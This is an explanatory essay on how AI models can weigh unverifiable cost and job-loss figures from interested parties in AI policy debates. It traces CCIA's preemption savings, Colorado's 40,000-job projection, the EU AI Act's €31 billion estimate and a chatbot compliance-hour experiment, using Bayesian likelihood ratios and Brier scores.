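# How AI models should treat unverifiable figures from interested parties in policy debates

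## What makes a figure unverifiable, and why is it a problem for AI models?

People in policy debates often support their case with exact figures that outsiders cannot check. Companies estimate what a rule would cost them, trade groups estimate how many jobs it would destroy, campaigners estimate how many lives it would save, and governments forecast the revenue it would raise. Journalists and officials have long had to decide how much weight to give such numbers. AI models now face the same decision when someone asks them to summarise or judge a policy debate.

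In November 2025, for example, the US Congress was considering whether to stop individual states from regulating AI, a step called federal preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Suppose a user pastes CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) into a chatbot and asks how preemption would affect the budget. If the chatbot answers "It would save $600 billion," it repeats the number correctly but presents a trade group's estimate as fact.

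An *unverifiable figure* is a number whose data, method or outcome the person or model reading it cannot check. This depends on the reader, since a model with web search can trace some numbers that a model without it cannot. Many unverifiable figures are probably accurate. An *interested party* is a speaker who stands to gain or lose money, power or reputation depending on what the audience believes. CCIA is one because, according to CFO Dive, it lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. Other examples are senators with a bill to pass, campaigners whose standing depends on a warning, and AI companies, including the one that built the chatbot.

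### Who reads policy through a chatbot

Legislators' staff already use AI models for policy analysis. The minority staff of the US Senate's health and labor committee (HELP), working for Senator Bernie Sanders, asked ChatGPT to review the federal government's catalogue of job descriptions and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. Their report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), said that nearly 100 million US jobs could be lost within ten years, including 3,310,372 in fast food and counter service. It added that no one knows exactly what will happen and that the analysis shares ChatGPT's limitations. A model produced this interested party's figure, but other chatbots will process it as a Senate committee's number.

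In March 2026, a Senate administrator cleared ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. The memo, published in full in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, lists summarising information and preparing briefing material among Copilot's uses, but it doesn't show how often aides do either. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that congressional staff use Claude and ChatGPT to draft legislation. They may not be using the best systems available, because Senate offices still had no authorisation for the more advanced tools in September 2026, according to McDaniel (2026) in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*. The weaknesses of ordinary chatbots therefore still matter for what senators' aides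 read.

The habit is less common among the public, but it is growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Of those users, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is, though the survey covers all kinds of news, not only policy debates. In the 27 markets where the researchers asked about clicking through, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, so more than half of these users usually see only the chatbot's wording. In the United States, about 56% of the 1,000 adults in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics.

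### Four kinds of number in one estimate

CCIA's $600 billion figure is the sum of $39 billion in savings on federal contracts and $561 billion in extra tax receipts. Breaking it down reveals four kinds of number that look alike.

A *measurement* is a count of something that happened. For example, the federal government committed roughly $759 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2023. CCIA credits that figure to the Government Accountability Office, so readers can check it. A *survey result* records what people answered. CCIA's claim that AI makes its users 15% more productive comes from Wagener (2025). *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* reports on polling that CCIA designed and ran with the firm Morning Consult. "Productivity" there means the additional hours that workers would have needed to do the same work without AI tools. Because workers reported this themselves,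 the 15% is decent evidence of what they believe but weaker evidence of how much time they actually saved.

A *model output* is a figure calculated from assumptions. The model may be a set of economic equations or, as with the Senate staff's job-loss figures, a chatbot. CCIA uses one from Penn Wharton, which estimates that AI will raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. A *stipulated assumption* is a number the author simply picks. CCIA supposes, without giving a source, that uniform national rules would raise AI adoption in professional services firms by "just 20%".

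CCIA then gets $39 billion by taking 20% of the 15% gain, which is 3%, and applying it to about $1.3 trillion of professional services contracts over ten years. Doubling the stipulated 20% would double the savings, however carefully anyone counted the contracts. The 20% is also ambiguous. CCIA's arithmetic works if it means that an extra 20 workers in every hundred take up AI. If it means that the number of users grows by a fifth, starting from the two in five workers Wagener found using AI across the whole economy, the gain is 1.2% and the savings are about $16 billion.

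The $561 billion figure depends on a larger, unlabeled assumption that all of AI's benefit to GDP comes from preemption. CCIA's table uses the official GDP forecast for the scenario without preemption, adds the entire 1.5% AI effect to the scenario with it, and counts 17.3% of the difference as tax. But CCIA argues only that adoption would probably slow without a federal law. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, the same method would give $56 billion, and the assumption would account for the other nine-tenths of the headline figure. I would not call the estimate dishonest on this evidence, since CCIA shows its working and anyone can redo it, but a summary that gave only the headline figure would hide the assumption.

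### Why outsiders cannot check

A figure can be unverifiable because the data behind it is private. If a delivery company announces that a proposed labour rule would raise its costs by 12%, only the company has the ledgers that could confirm it. A figure can also rest on an undisclosed method, as when a consultancy publishes a job-loss total and names public statistics as its input but doesn't explain the steps in between. CCIA's $600 billion estimate mostly avoids both problems, but it can't be fully checked against the outcome, even in the future, because it is the difference between two federal budgets, one with preemption and one without, and only one of them will exist. The same is true of the projection, repeated by Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, that Colorado's AI law will leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs.

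These obstacles call for different responses. An auditor could inspect the ledgers, and the consultancy could publish its steps. Anyone can check a forecast of next year's unemployment rate once the actual rate is published. But neither waiting nor disclosure will show what would have happened under the budget that Congress did not choose, so a reader can only examine the assumptions behind the estimate.

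### Summarising, judging and estimating

A question about the $600 billion may be asking for any of three things, and users seldom spell out which.

*Summarising* means reporting what CCIA claimed. A good summary can contain a false number, provided it has *attribution*, meaning it states who makes the claim and on what basis. *Judging* means saying whether the claim is true or well supported, which takes evidence from outside the document. Sometimes the correct verdict is that nobody can tell. *Estimating* means giving the model's own figure or range, with CCIA's number as one piece of evidence among several. The same number therefore needs different treatment in each task. A model should include the $600 billion in a summary even if the number is doubtful, but it should not adopt the number unaltered as its own forecast.

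Even summarising, which sounds like the easiest task, goes wrong in ways that ordinary tests miss. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise European Parliament debates. Standard automatic scores measure overlap in wording or meaning between summary and source, and they can rate a summary highly even when it reports that a speaker supported a measure they opposed. The researchers therefore measured how well the summaries represented each speaker. The models tended to drop speeches from the middle of a debate, and they represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully and left-of-centre parties more faithfully. The party gap came mainly from omission rather than distortion. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help, but having them first summarise each speech under fixed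 headings (issue, position, argument, proposal) and then combine the results reduced the bias against mid-debate speakers. In a debate over figures, this sort of omission could leave one side's number in the summary with no sign that anyone had disputed it.

### Four errors

*Lost attribution* means restating a party's claim as fact without saying who made it. The chatbot's answer about the budget was an example.

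Dismissing a figure because of its source is the opposite mistake. The figure of $759 billion in federal contracts, for example, is no less reliable when a lobby group quotes it.

A model may also try to be fair by treating every side's figures as equally good. Presenting CCIA's $600 billion beside the Senate staff's 100 million jobs looks balanced but doesn't show the reader how either number was produced. One may be much better supported than the other, or both may be poor.

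A model that distrusts the $600 billion figure might also replace it with an invented one. If it offers "closer to $80 billion" with no calculation behind it, the reader has a second unverifiable figure, and this one can't be traced even to an interested party. Models do fill gaps with invented details. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) cites a check of research proposals that a leading model had drafted without grounding in the literature, which found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated. The $56 billion figure above is different because anyone can see the one assumption that produced it and change it.

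Kubsch applies a distinction from signal detection theory to people who check AI output, and it also applies to AI models that check people's claims. *Sensitivity* is how well an evaluator tells sound claims from unsound ones. The *criterion* is how sound a claim must seem before the evaluator trusts it. A model that repeats every lobby figure and a model that rejects every lobby figure may both have no sensitivity and differ only in their criterion. Making a credulous model warier can therefore produce *blanket scepticism*, which lowers trust in all figures. Users need *selective discernment*, which lowers trust in unsound figures while keeping it in sound ones.

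### Odds, calibration and the Brier score

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing one's mind, and it is simplest in odds. Say a model starts with a 20% probability that a proposed rule would cost firms more than $1 billion a year. That is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A trade association then publishes an estimate above $1 billion. The rule is:

> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the association would publish such an estimate 90% of the time when the cost really is that high, and 60% of the time when it isn't. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, the new odds are 0.375, and the probability rises to 27% (0.375 divided by 1.375). Now suppose an auditor with no stake would report a high cost 80% of the time when it is real and 10% when it isn't. The auditor's report has a ratio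 of 8 and would raise the same model's probability to 67%. The gap between those results reflects a *discount*, which is the reduction in a figure's influence on an estimate because of who gives it or how they made it.

If the association would publish the same estimate whatever the real cost, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. To lower it, the model would need a reason to think the association is more likely to publish a high estimate when the real cost is low than when it is high. People often skip this step in the name of healthy scepticism about lobbyists, and treat an uninformative estimate as evidence for the other side. In practice, the hard part is estimating the 90% and the 60%, because no one supplies them.

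*Calibration* is how well stated confidence matches how often claims made with that confidence turn out to be true. If a model assigns 80% probability to 50 claims and 40 of them are true, it is calibrated at that level. But a calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. If five of ten claims are true and a model assigns 50% to each, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which five are true.

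The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, catches the difference. For each claim, subtract the stated probability from the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false) and square the result, then average over all the claims. Lower is better. Here are three ways of handling those ten claims:

| Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | Yes | 0.25 |
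| 80% for five, of which four are true; 20% for five, of which one is true | Yes | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% for those same two groups | No | 0.20 |

The top row shows blanket scepticism and the middle row shows selective discernment. The bottom row sorts the claims as well as the middle one but scores worse because it is overconfident. The score, where lower is better, also rewards a model for stating its actual confidence. A model that believes a claim is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it hedges at 50%, and 0.30 if it claims certainty.

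All of this scoring requires outcomes, and a figure is unverifiable partly because there is no outcome to check it against. Nobody will ever be able to score a forecast about CCIA's $600 billion figure, for example. The best available substitute is to score a model on similar claims that were eventually resolved, such as past cost estimates for rules that later took effect, and to assume that its judgement carries over to claims that never will be.

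## What can a model check when the underlying data are missing?

An AI model that cannot see the data behind a figure can still find out how someone produced it. That usually takes only published documents and some arithmetic. Six checks do most of the work:

1. Find where the figure first appeared. Its *provenance* is the chain from the quoted figure back to the data or assumption it started from, and a condition can drop out at any link.
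2. Identify the kind of number, since measurements, survey results, model outputs and stipulated assumptions go wrong in different ways.
3. Locate the assumption that drives the result, meaning the one that moves it most when it changes.
4. Compare the figure with known totals, such as a state's workforce or an industry's spending.
5. Vary the driving assumption across a believable range and see which conclusions survive.
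6. Count independent sources and ignore repetitions. Ten articles that quote one study add nothing to it, although repetition can sway AI models as it does people.

These checks seldom prove a figure right or wrong, but they give the reader a smaller question to think about than whether the figure is true, such as whether this law would raise a hospital's costs by 1%.

### Colorado's 40,000 lost jobs

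In 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad state law on AI, to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, medical care and similar matters. Companies using such systems would have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year, and developers to document how their systems worked. In November 2025, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that a study by the Common Sense Institute "projects the law will cost Colorado 40,000 jobs". A chatbot answering a question about the law could easily find that sentence first.

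The 40,000 figure had appeared three months earlier in *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), published by the Common Sense Institute, which describes itself as nonpartisan and as "a leading voice for free enterprise". It comes from REMI, a commercial economic model that traces how a change in one industry spreads through a region. Young and colleagues raised production costs in the model by 1% in finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services, and it projected roughly 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030. The results for the six sectors add up to about 39,300, so the total is at least consistent with its parts.

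The result depends mainly on the assumed 1% rise in costs, which Young and colleagues chose themselves. They give three reasons: they wanted to be conservative, they had little data and faced great uncertainty, and they wanted to show that "even a minimal cost burden" could do significant economic damage. The first reason is hard to assess because a figure is conservative only in comparison with some estimate of the true cost, and they had none for these sectors. Scarce data would justify a range better than a single value. The third reason explains why someone might run the scenario, but it is not evidence that the law would raise costs by that much. The study is reasonable as a what-if exercise, in which REMI predicts that a 1% rise in costs would eliminate about 40,000 jobs.

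The 1% applies to everything a sector spends on production, including wages and rent, whereas the law covered only certain uses of AI. In a separate run, Young and colleagues assumed the law would raise spending on human resources technology by 10%, or $99.4 million a year across the state, and REMI projected 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030. If jobs fall in proportion to costs in both runs, 40,000 lost jobs correspond to about $2.7 billion a year in compliance costs, 27 times as much as in that run.

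The study describes its largest sectors using four occupational groups with about 990,000 workers in total, which makes the cost roughly $2,700 per worker. These groups are broader than the sectors, so the real cost per worker would be higher. Young and colleagues also cite the research firm Gartner's estimate that companies spend $2,810 per employee on all human resources functions. The burden they call minimal is therefore about as large as an average employer's entire human resources budget. Some banks might face that cost, but it seems far too high for a typical school or clinic.

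The scope of the law raises another doubt. Finance and healthcare account for about 23,300 of the 39,300 lost jobs, and Young and colleagues applied the 1% to all of both sectors. But the 2024 law exempted many of the organisations in those sectors, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

A model can easily vary the assumption if the effect is proportional. A cost increase of 0.1% would mean about 4,000 fewer jobs, and 0.5% would mean 20,000. At any of these values, compliance would cost something and some jobs would go, but the headline figure depends on which value is used. The study also mostly leaves out effects on consumers, so even a perfect version would not show whether the law was worth having.

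For companies that develop AI, Young and colleagues give three estimates of job losses, the largest almost a hundred times the smallest. All three draw on research by the economists Jia, Jin and Wagman on venture capital after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. Applying a 17% drop in venture deals to Colorado gave 328 fewer jobs in 2030. Using a 39.6% drop in the money raised per deal gave 764, which Young and colleagues call "a more likely scenario". Applying that same drop, rounded to 40%, to the technology sector's entire contribution to economic growth gave 30,359. This last estimate has the least support, because a fall in venture funding mainly affects start-ups and the technology sector also includes large, established employers.

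The study's list of key findings gives only the 30,359 figure, with the words "could reach as high as". A chatbot that read only this summary would miss the scenario the researchers thought more likely. It would also pick up an error, because the summary lists $8.9 billion as lost personal income, while the body lists that amount as lost business sales and puts lost personal income at $4.1 billion.

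### How an assumption became a projection

Crenshaw and Richards quote the 40,000 figure accurately but leave out the assumption behind it, a 1% rise in production costs. Young and colleagues had already begun to drop that assumption in their own summary, which first explains the 1% scenario but then says that the bill "would cause" the losses.

The second claim in the Chamber's article changed more. Crenshaw and Richards write that the institute "also projects a 1% decline in productivity in Colorado resulting from the law". Young and colleagues projected no such decline. The number appears in their review of other studies and comes from the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. *The $38 Billion Mistake* (Longe, 2025) describes how that think tank estimated the cost of strict AI rules to Florida: "we assumed that businesses would become 1% less efficient".

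| Publication | Status of the 1% fall in productivity |
|---|---|
| Longe, June 2025 | An assumption about Florida, made together with a second one about individual workers |
| Young and colleagues, August 2025 | Florida's assumption, tried out on Colorado with the words "If this were to occur" |
| Crenshaw and Richards, November 2025 | Something the Common Sense Institute "projects" for Colorado |

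In REMI, production costs and productivity are separate inputs with different effects, even though a company that needs 1% more of everything to make the same product has both higher costs and lower productivity. Higher costs make companies less competitive, which reduces employment. Lower productivity forces companies to hire more people at first to maintain output, so Young and colleagues' productivity run shows job gains in the early years and losses later. Their cost scenario covers six sectors, while their productivity scenario covers the whole state. A chatbot that presented the two results as one finding would be merging different experiments.

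Young and colleagues defend the borrowed 1% by comparing it with published estimates that AI will add between 0.1% and 1.5% to productivity growth. On those estimates, losing 1% would eliminate at least two-thirds of AI's benefit. CCIA made a similar assumption when it credited federal preemption with all of AI's effect on GDP.

Crenshaw and Richards extrapolate from this starting point to the whole country. They write that rules like Colorado's could slow small businesses' AI investment by 0.17% and eliminate 92,000 jobs, while the fall in productivity could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. They don't explain how they arrived at the 0.17%.

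Comparing sizes exposes problems with both results. Colorado has only about 2% of US jobs, so if its law would destroy 40,000 of them, similar rules nationwide should destroy far more than 92,000. The 92,000 figure must rest on a much milder assumption than the Colorado figure that appears just before it. The $53.7 billion national loss is hard to reconcile with Longe's estimate of $38 billion a year for Florida alone, which would be about 70% of that loss in a state with roughly one in fifteen of the country's workers. Longe used a different economic model and also assumed that individual workers, especially high earners, would become less productive. Either choice might explain the gap, but in any case the size of the loss depends on more than the assumption of "a 1% fall in productivity".

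These publications all trace back to two think tanks, and neither had measured what complying with such a law costs. The repetition could easily make them look like a body of evidence. The Common Sense Institute (2025) posted the Colorado study as both a web page and a PDF, and the Chamber built on it. The James Madison Institute later wrote that it had "calculated" the $38 billion. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers*, an opinion column in The Colorado Sun, warned that "by one estimate" the law had put 30,000 jobs at risk. That figure is the highest of the three developer scenarios, but the column omits its source and the assumption behind it.

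Nobody will ever be able to check the 40,000 figure against the original Colorado law's effects, because that law was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Colorado first postponed it from February to June 30, 2026. During those months the federal government joined a lawsuit against it, and a court stayed its enforcement (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement that drops the impact assessments and risk programmes. Colorado's job figures after the new law takes effect in January 2027 can't be used to check the 40,000 either, because the new law imposes lighter duties and covers many banks and healthcare organisations that the old one exempted.

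Official figures need the same checks because they can also depend on assumptions, as the 40,000 did. The legislature's nonpartisan staff originally estimated that state agencies would need no extra money for the 2024 law, because they assumed it applied to none of the agencies' existing computer systems. Software companies then built generative AI into ordinary office products, and the state's technology office had to catalogue them and evaluate their risk, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026).

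There may be no official estimate of what the replacement law's detailed rules will cost businesses. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that the state has published no quantitative analysis of the rules. The complaint is reasonable, and the gap matters for chatbots too, because the only number a search turns up may be an interested party's estimate, which is no better supported for being the only one available.

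### The €31 billion dispute in Europe

In July 2021, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Mueller (2021) wrote in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that it "will cost the European economy €31 billion over the next five years". Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. Within days, The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) advised readers to check the biographies of such think tanks' board members. Checking them is a fair way to learn about a speaker's stake, but it can't show whether €31 billion is too high.

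The more useful reply came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank whose data Mueller had used. The data came from a study CEPS had written for the European Commission with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) traced the €31 billion to the study's estimate that complying would add as much as 17% to the cost of an AI system. Mueller had probably multiplied that 17% by the highest forecast of all AI investment in Europe from 2021 to 2025. But the Act's main duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which the study assumed would be 10% of all AI systems. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%.

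If CEPS reconstructed the method correctly, anyone can redo the calculation. A cost of €31 billion at 17% implies about €182 billion of AI investment over the five years, and the result then depends on how much of that investment is high-risk:

| Share of AI investment that is high-risk | Cost at 17% |
|---|---|
| 5% | €1.6 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion |
| 35% | €10.9 billion |
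| 100% | €31 billion |

The 35% row uses Mueller's estimate of the share of the economy in high-risk sectors. CEPS objects that the Act regulates particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers only systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. Yet even if 35% of AI investment were high-risk under Mueller's broad definition, the cost would be about a third of the headline figure. All the rows may also be too high, because the full 17% applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements.

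Mueller had an answer. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), he said that his figure included the cost of setting up a quality management system, the documented procedures that a provider of high-risk AI must follow. Commission staff had left this cost out of their assessment because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. CEPS put the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. (Mueller's widely quoted "up to €400,000" for a small business is probably the top of that range plus one year's maintenance.)

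With a 10% high-risk share, quality management would have to account for nearly €28 billion to fill the gap. That would take about 40,000 companies, each building a quality management system from scratch at the highest price and maintaining it for five years. A reader who finds this plausible can defend a figure close to €31 billion, rather than the roughly €3 billion that follows from the view of the Commission's staff.

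Mueller himself said that "the debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", and CEPS's first objection was about the same fraction. But CEPS had not measured it either. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, quoted the study's statement that "the actual proportion is unknown". CEPS also had an interest in the argument, since it was defending its own work for the Commission, which had proposed the Act. It conceded that other researchers could reasonably challenge its assumption that 10% of AI systems are high-risk. Its estimate is therefore uncertain too, though applying the full 17% to every AI system in Europe is much harder to justify.

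Finding the first publication would also have prevented confusion about where the numbers came from. Mueller attributed them to the Commission's impact assessment, but CEPS found that the pages he cited do not exist in that document. They are in the separate study that CEPS and its partners wrote. An EU official made the same complaint to Tech Monitor. A chatbot that looked for the figure in the official assessment would not have found it and might have wrongly concluded that Mueller had made it up.

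The €31bn figure is still in use, although the dispute over it has ended. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* repeats it in the headline, cites documents from 2025, and lists the Commission's support study first among its references. By then, the five years in Mueller's forecast were nearly over. Goodwin notes that EU bodies were still agreeing to delay the Act's implementation in May 2026.

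### More than 1,100 bills

A figure can mislead even when the count behind it is sound. Crenshaw and Richards write that state legislators introduced "over 1,100 AI-related bills" in 2025, and warn that this "growing patchwork of state regulations" will stifle businesses. The count looks about right, since a database at Vanderbilt University listed 1,065 such bills by August 11 of that year. But a bill imposes no costs until it becomes law, and many AI bills would impose few even then.

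In *Debunking The Deregulators*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, Winters and Weiland (2025) answered the argument. Using the Vanderbilt database, they found that governors had signed 219 of the 1,065 bills, or 21%. Some AI bills only create task forces or allocate funding, so for bills that regulate private companies in general, they used a narrower list kept by the International Association of Privacy Professionals. It had 56 bills in July, six of which had passed.

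The number of state AI measures in 2025 could be 1,100, 219, 56 or 6, depending on what the speaker counts. Young and colleagues found the same problem in counts of states. The privacy association counted four states with a general AI law, while researchers at Stanford counted 15 that had adopted AI legislation of some kind. A chatbot that repeats any of these numbers should say what that number includes.

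The small numbers don't settle the argument either, because Crenshaw and Richards also claim that companies operating nationwide must in effect follow the strictest state's law. If they are right, one demanding law in a large state is enough to cause the problem, and six could cause a serious one. But then the 1,100 figure adds nothing to their case, which depends on what the strictest laws require.

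The Consumer Federation also has a stake, so its figures deserve the same treatment as the Chamber's. In October 2026, it joined the privacy group EPIC in urging Colorado to strengthen its draft AI rules. Winters and Weiland write that the 846 unsigned bills had stalled, failed or been vetoed, but their data stopped on August 11, when some bills were still pending. In November, Crenshaw and Richards mentioned a New York bill that had only recently gone to the governor. If a tenth of the 846 later became law, the total would rise from 219 to about 304, or 29% of all the bills. "Most did not become law" would still be true, but Winters and Weiland's claim that "very few" did was already doubtful at one in five.

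They also argue that 1,000 bills is not many, because AI bills make up only 0.4% of the nearly 250,000 bills states consider in a year. They give no source for the 250,000 and assume that the previous year's total would hold for 2025. That total averages 5,000 bills per state, which a chatbot with web search could compare with legislatures' own records. The missing source matters little here, because halving the total would only raise the share to about 0.9%. The argument is weak because a company's costs depend on the AI laws it must follow, not on how many bills legislators introduced about roads or schools.

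A model should read even a friendly fact-check to the end, because it may contain small inconsistencies. Winters and Weiland list New York, Illinois, Texas, California and Maryland as the states with the most AI bills, then write a few paragraphs later that California and Illinois rank first and second. If the first list is in order, the two statements can't both be right, and a chatbot would need the database to tell which is correct.

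Some claims on this side of the debate contain no number to trace. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law, told a committee that the law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending on influence. Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) quotes the remark but gives no sum. Lobbying disclosures might supply one, but they wouldn't show that money decided the outcome, because Rodriguez also pointed to the Trump administration's opposition to state AI rules.

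### When the chatbot produces the figure

In each of these disputes, people produced the numbers and a chatbot might repeat them, but Rinehart (2025) had chatbots produce the numbers for *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*. Rinehart was writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that has also argued against regulating AI, for instance in *Governor DeSantis Should Champion AI Innovation, Not Regulate It*. The experiment had a reasonable motive, since official estimates of paperwork often rest on an analyst's judgement, and government auditors have found large errors in both directions.

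Rinehart told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a company facing new rules, and asked each how many hours compliance would take. Two of the rules were Californian. One required companies to assess privacy risks, and the other covered automated decisions about matters such as loans and jobs. The third was a proposed federal rule that would have made developers of the most advanced AI models report to the Commerce Department. The answers for the first year were:

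| Rule | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources", which suggests that governments systematically underestimate these costs. The table doesn't support "consistently". ChatGPT's estimate for federal reporting is below the official one, its range for automated decisions is mostly below, and its range for risk assessments includes the official figure. For later years, the chatbots' estimates were higher on both California rules, though ChatGPT's 40 to 150 hours for automated decisions overlaps the official 36 to 108.

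The larger problem is that Rinehart had no record of the hours any company actually spent. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a chatbot's estimate or the government's is wrong when they differ. Rinehart was partly inspired by a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 real people, had language models imitate them, and measured how well the imitations matched. Researchers could do the same for compliance by interviewing compliance officers and comparing the simulated hours with their timesheets, but Rinehart gave the chatbots only a role to play. Readers also shouldn't treat the three chatbots' estimates as independent, because companies train chatbots on much of the same public text. That text may well include the objections that the US Chamber and CCIA filed against the federal estimate, which both called too low.

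Rinehart then turned the hours into dollars, and there is a discrepancy in the size of the totals that is unrelated to AI. The article quotes official costs for California's risk assessments of about $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. Over ten years, that adds up to between $0.5 billion and $0.8 billion, or less if future costs are discounted. Yet the article puts the ten-year cost at $4.4 billion to $7 billion.

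The totals based on the chatbots' answers are too high by a similar factor. At the top of Claude and Grok's range, a company would spend 580 hours in the first year and 240 in each of the next nine. At the article's wage of $56.40 an hour, that comes to about $8 billion for all 52,326 companies covered by California's privacy law. The published figure is $74.1 billion, and a misplaced decimal point would explain both gaps.

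Rinehart also says that Claude and Grok's cost estimates for risk assessments are ten times the official ones. Part of that difference arises because the official total averages three scenarios, in which a quarter, half or all of the companies must comply, while the chatbot total includes every company. If both totals include every company, the ratio falls to about six.

Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers the chatbots' answers as a "gut check", and the article links to the full chats so readers can inspect them. Another chatbot could leave out these cautions and repeat the $74.1 billion as the American Enterprise Institute's own estimate, as with the Senate staff's job-loss figures. A chatbot asked the original question can make this less likely by listing the tasks, hours and wages it assumed and stating that it has no timesheets to compare them with.

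## How much should a speaker's stake lower confidence in a figure?

Even a careful reader often finds a figure that no outsider can check. For instance, no public document could show whether the 1% rise in costs behind the figure of 40,000 lost jobs in Colorado was realistic. The reader then has to decide how much to rely on a speaker who may have a stake in the answer.

No standard percentage reduction in confidence suits every speaker with a stake. A stake matters only insofar as it affects the speaker's *reporting policy*, the known or guessed rule for which figures the speaker publishes in which circumstances. One trade group might publish alarming estimates whatever its members' costs are. Another with the same stake might publish them mostly when costs really are high, so its estimates deserve much more weight.

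### The same lobby reporting "high" and "low"

Take again the proposed rule with a 20% chance of costing firms more than $1 billion a year, and a neutral analyst as accurate as the auditor in that example (80% "high" reports if the cost is high, 10% if it isn't). A lobby that opposes the rule would report a high cost 95% of the time if it is real and 70% of the time if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives these results:

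| Report | Likelihood ratio | The 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst reports "high" | 8 | 67% |
| Lobby reports "high" | 1.36 | 25% |
| Analyst reports "low" | 0.22 | 5% |
| Lobby reports "low" | 0.17 | 4% |

The lobby's "high" is weak evidence because the lobby would probably report "high" even if the cost were low. Its "low" is slightly stronger evidence than the analyst's. When the cost is high, the analyst mistakenly reports "low" 20% of the time, but the lobby does so only 5% of the time, because the mistake would hurt its cause.

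These two results depend on each other. With these numbers, the lobby reports "high" three times in four, and the reader's probability must average out at the original 20%. A reader who barely reacts to the expected report therefore has to react strongly to the unexpected one. A chatbot that discounts everything a lobby publishes will react too weakly to the unexpected report.

US federal courts reason similarly. They normally exclude hearsay, but they may admit an absent person's statement if it was so damaging to that person's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

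It can be hard to tell whether a statement really is against the speaker's interest. A large company may welcome an expensive rule that its smaller competitors can't afford. An AI company that predicts its products will eliminate millions of jobs seems to be damaging itself, but it is also telling investors that the products are powerful. A statement against interest is also evidence only if the speaker's reports depend at least a little on the facts. If a lobby reports "high" 95% of the time whatever the true cost, its rare "low" has a likelihood ratio of 1.

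Nobody knows the 70% exactly, but the answer is not very sensitive to it. If the lobby would report a high cost half the time even when the cost isn't high, its report raises the probability from 20% to 32%. If it would do so 95% of the time, the probability stays at 20%. A model that can only place the rate somewhere between 50% and 95% can still conclude that the report should raise the probability modestly at most.

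### Choosing among honest estimates

A speaker can mislead without anyone lying. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $100 million, and a trade association commissions estimates from five consultancies. Each consultancy is honest and unbiased, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20 million. The association publishes the highest estimate. The highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, so the published figure will average about $123 million. With ten estimates to choose from, the average excess grows to 1.54 standard deviations, or about $31 million.

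A reader who knew all this could correct for it by subtracting $23 million. The corrected figure would typically be wrong by about $13 million, compared with $20 million for a single estimate picked at random. Selection misleads readers who don't know how many estimates there were or how the association chose between them. If the consultancies share data and assumptions, their estimates will be closer together and the association will gain less by choosing, but all five may be wrong in the same direction.

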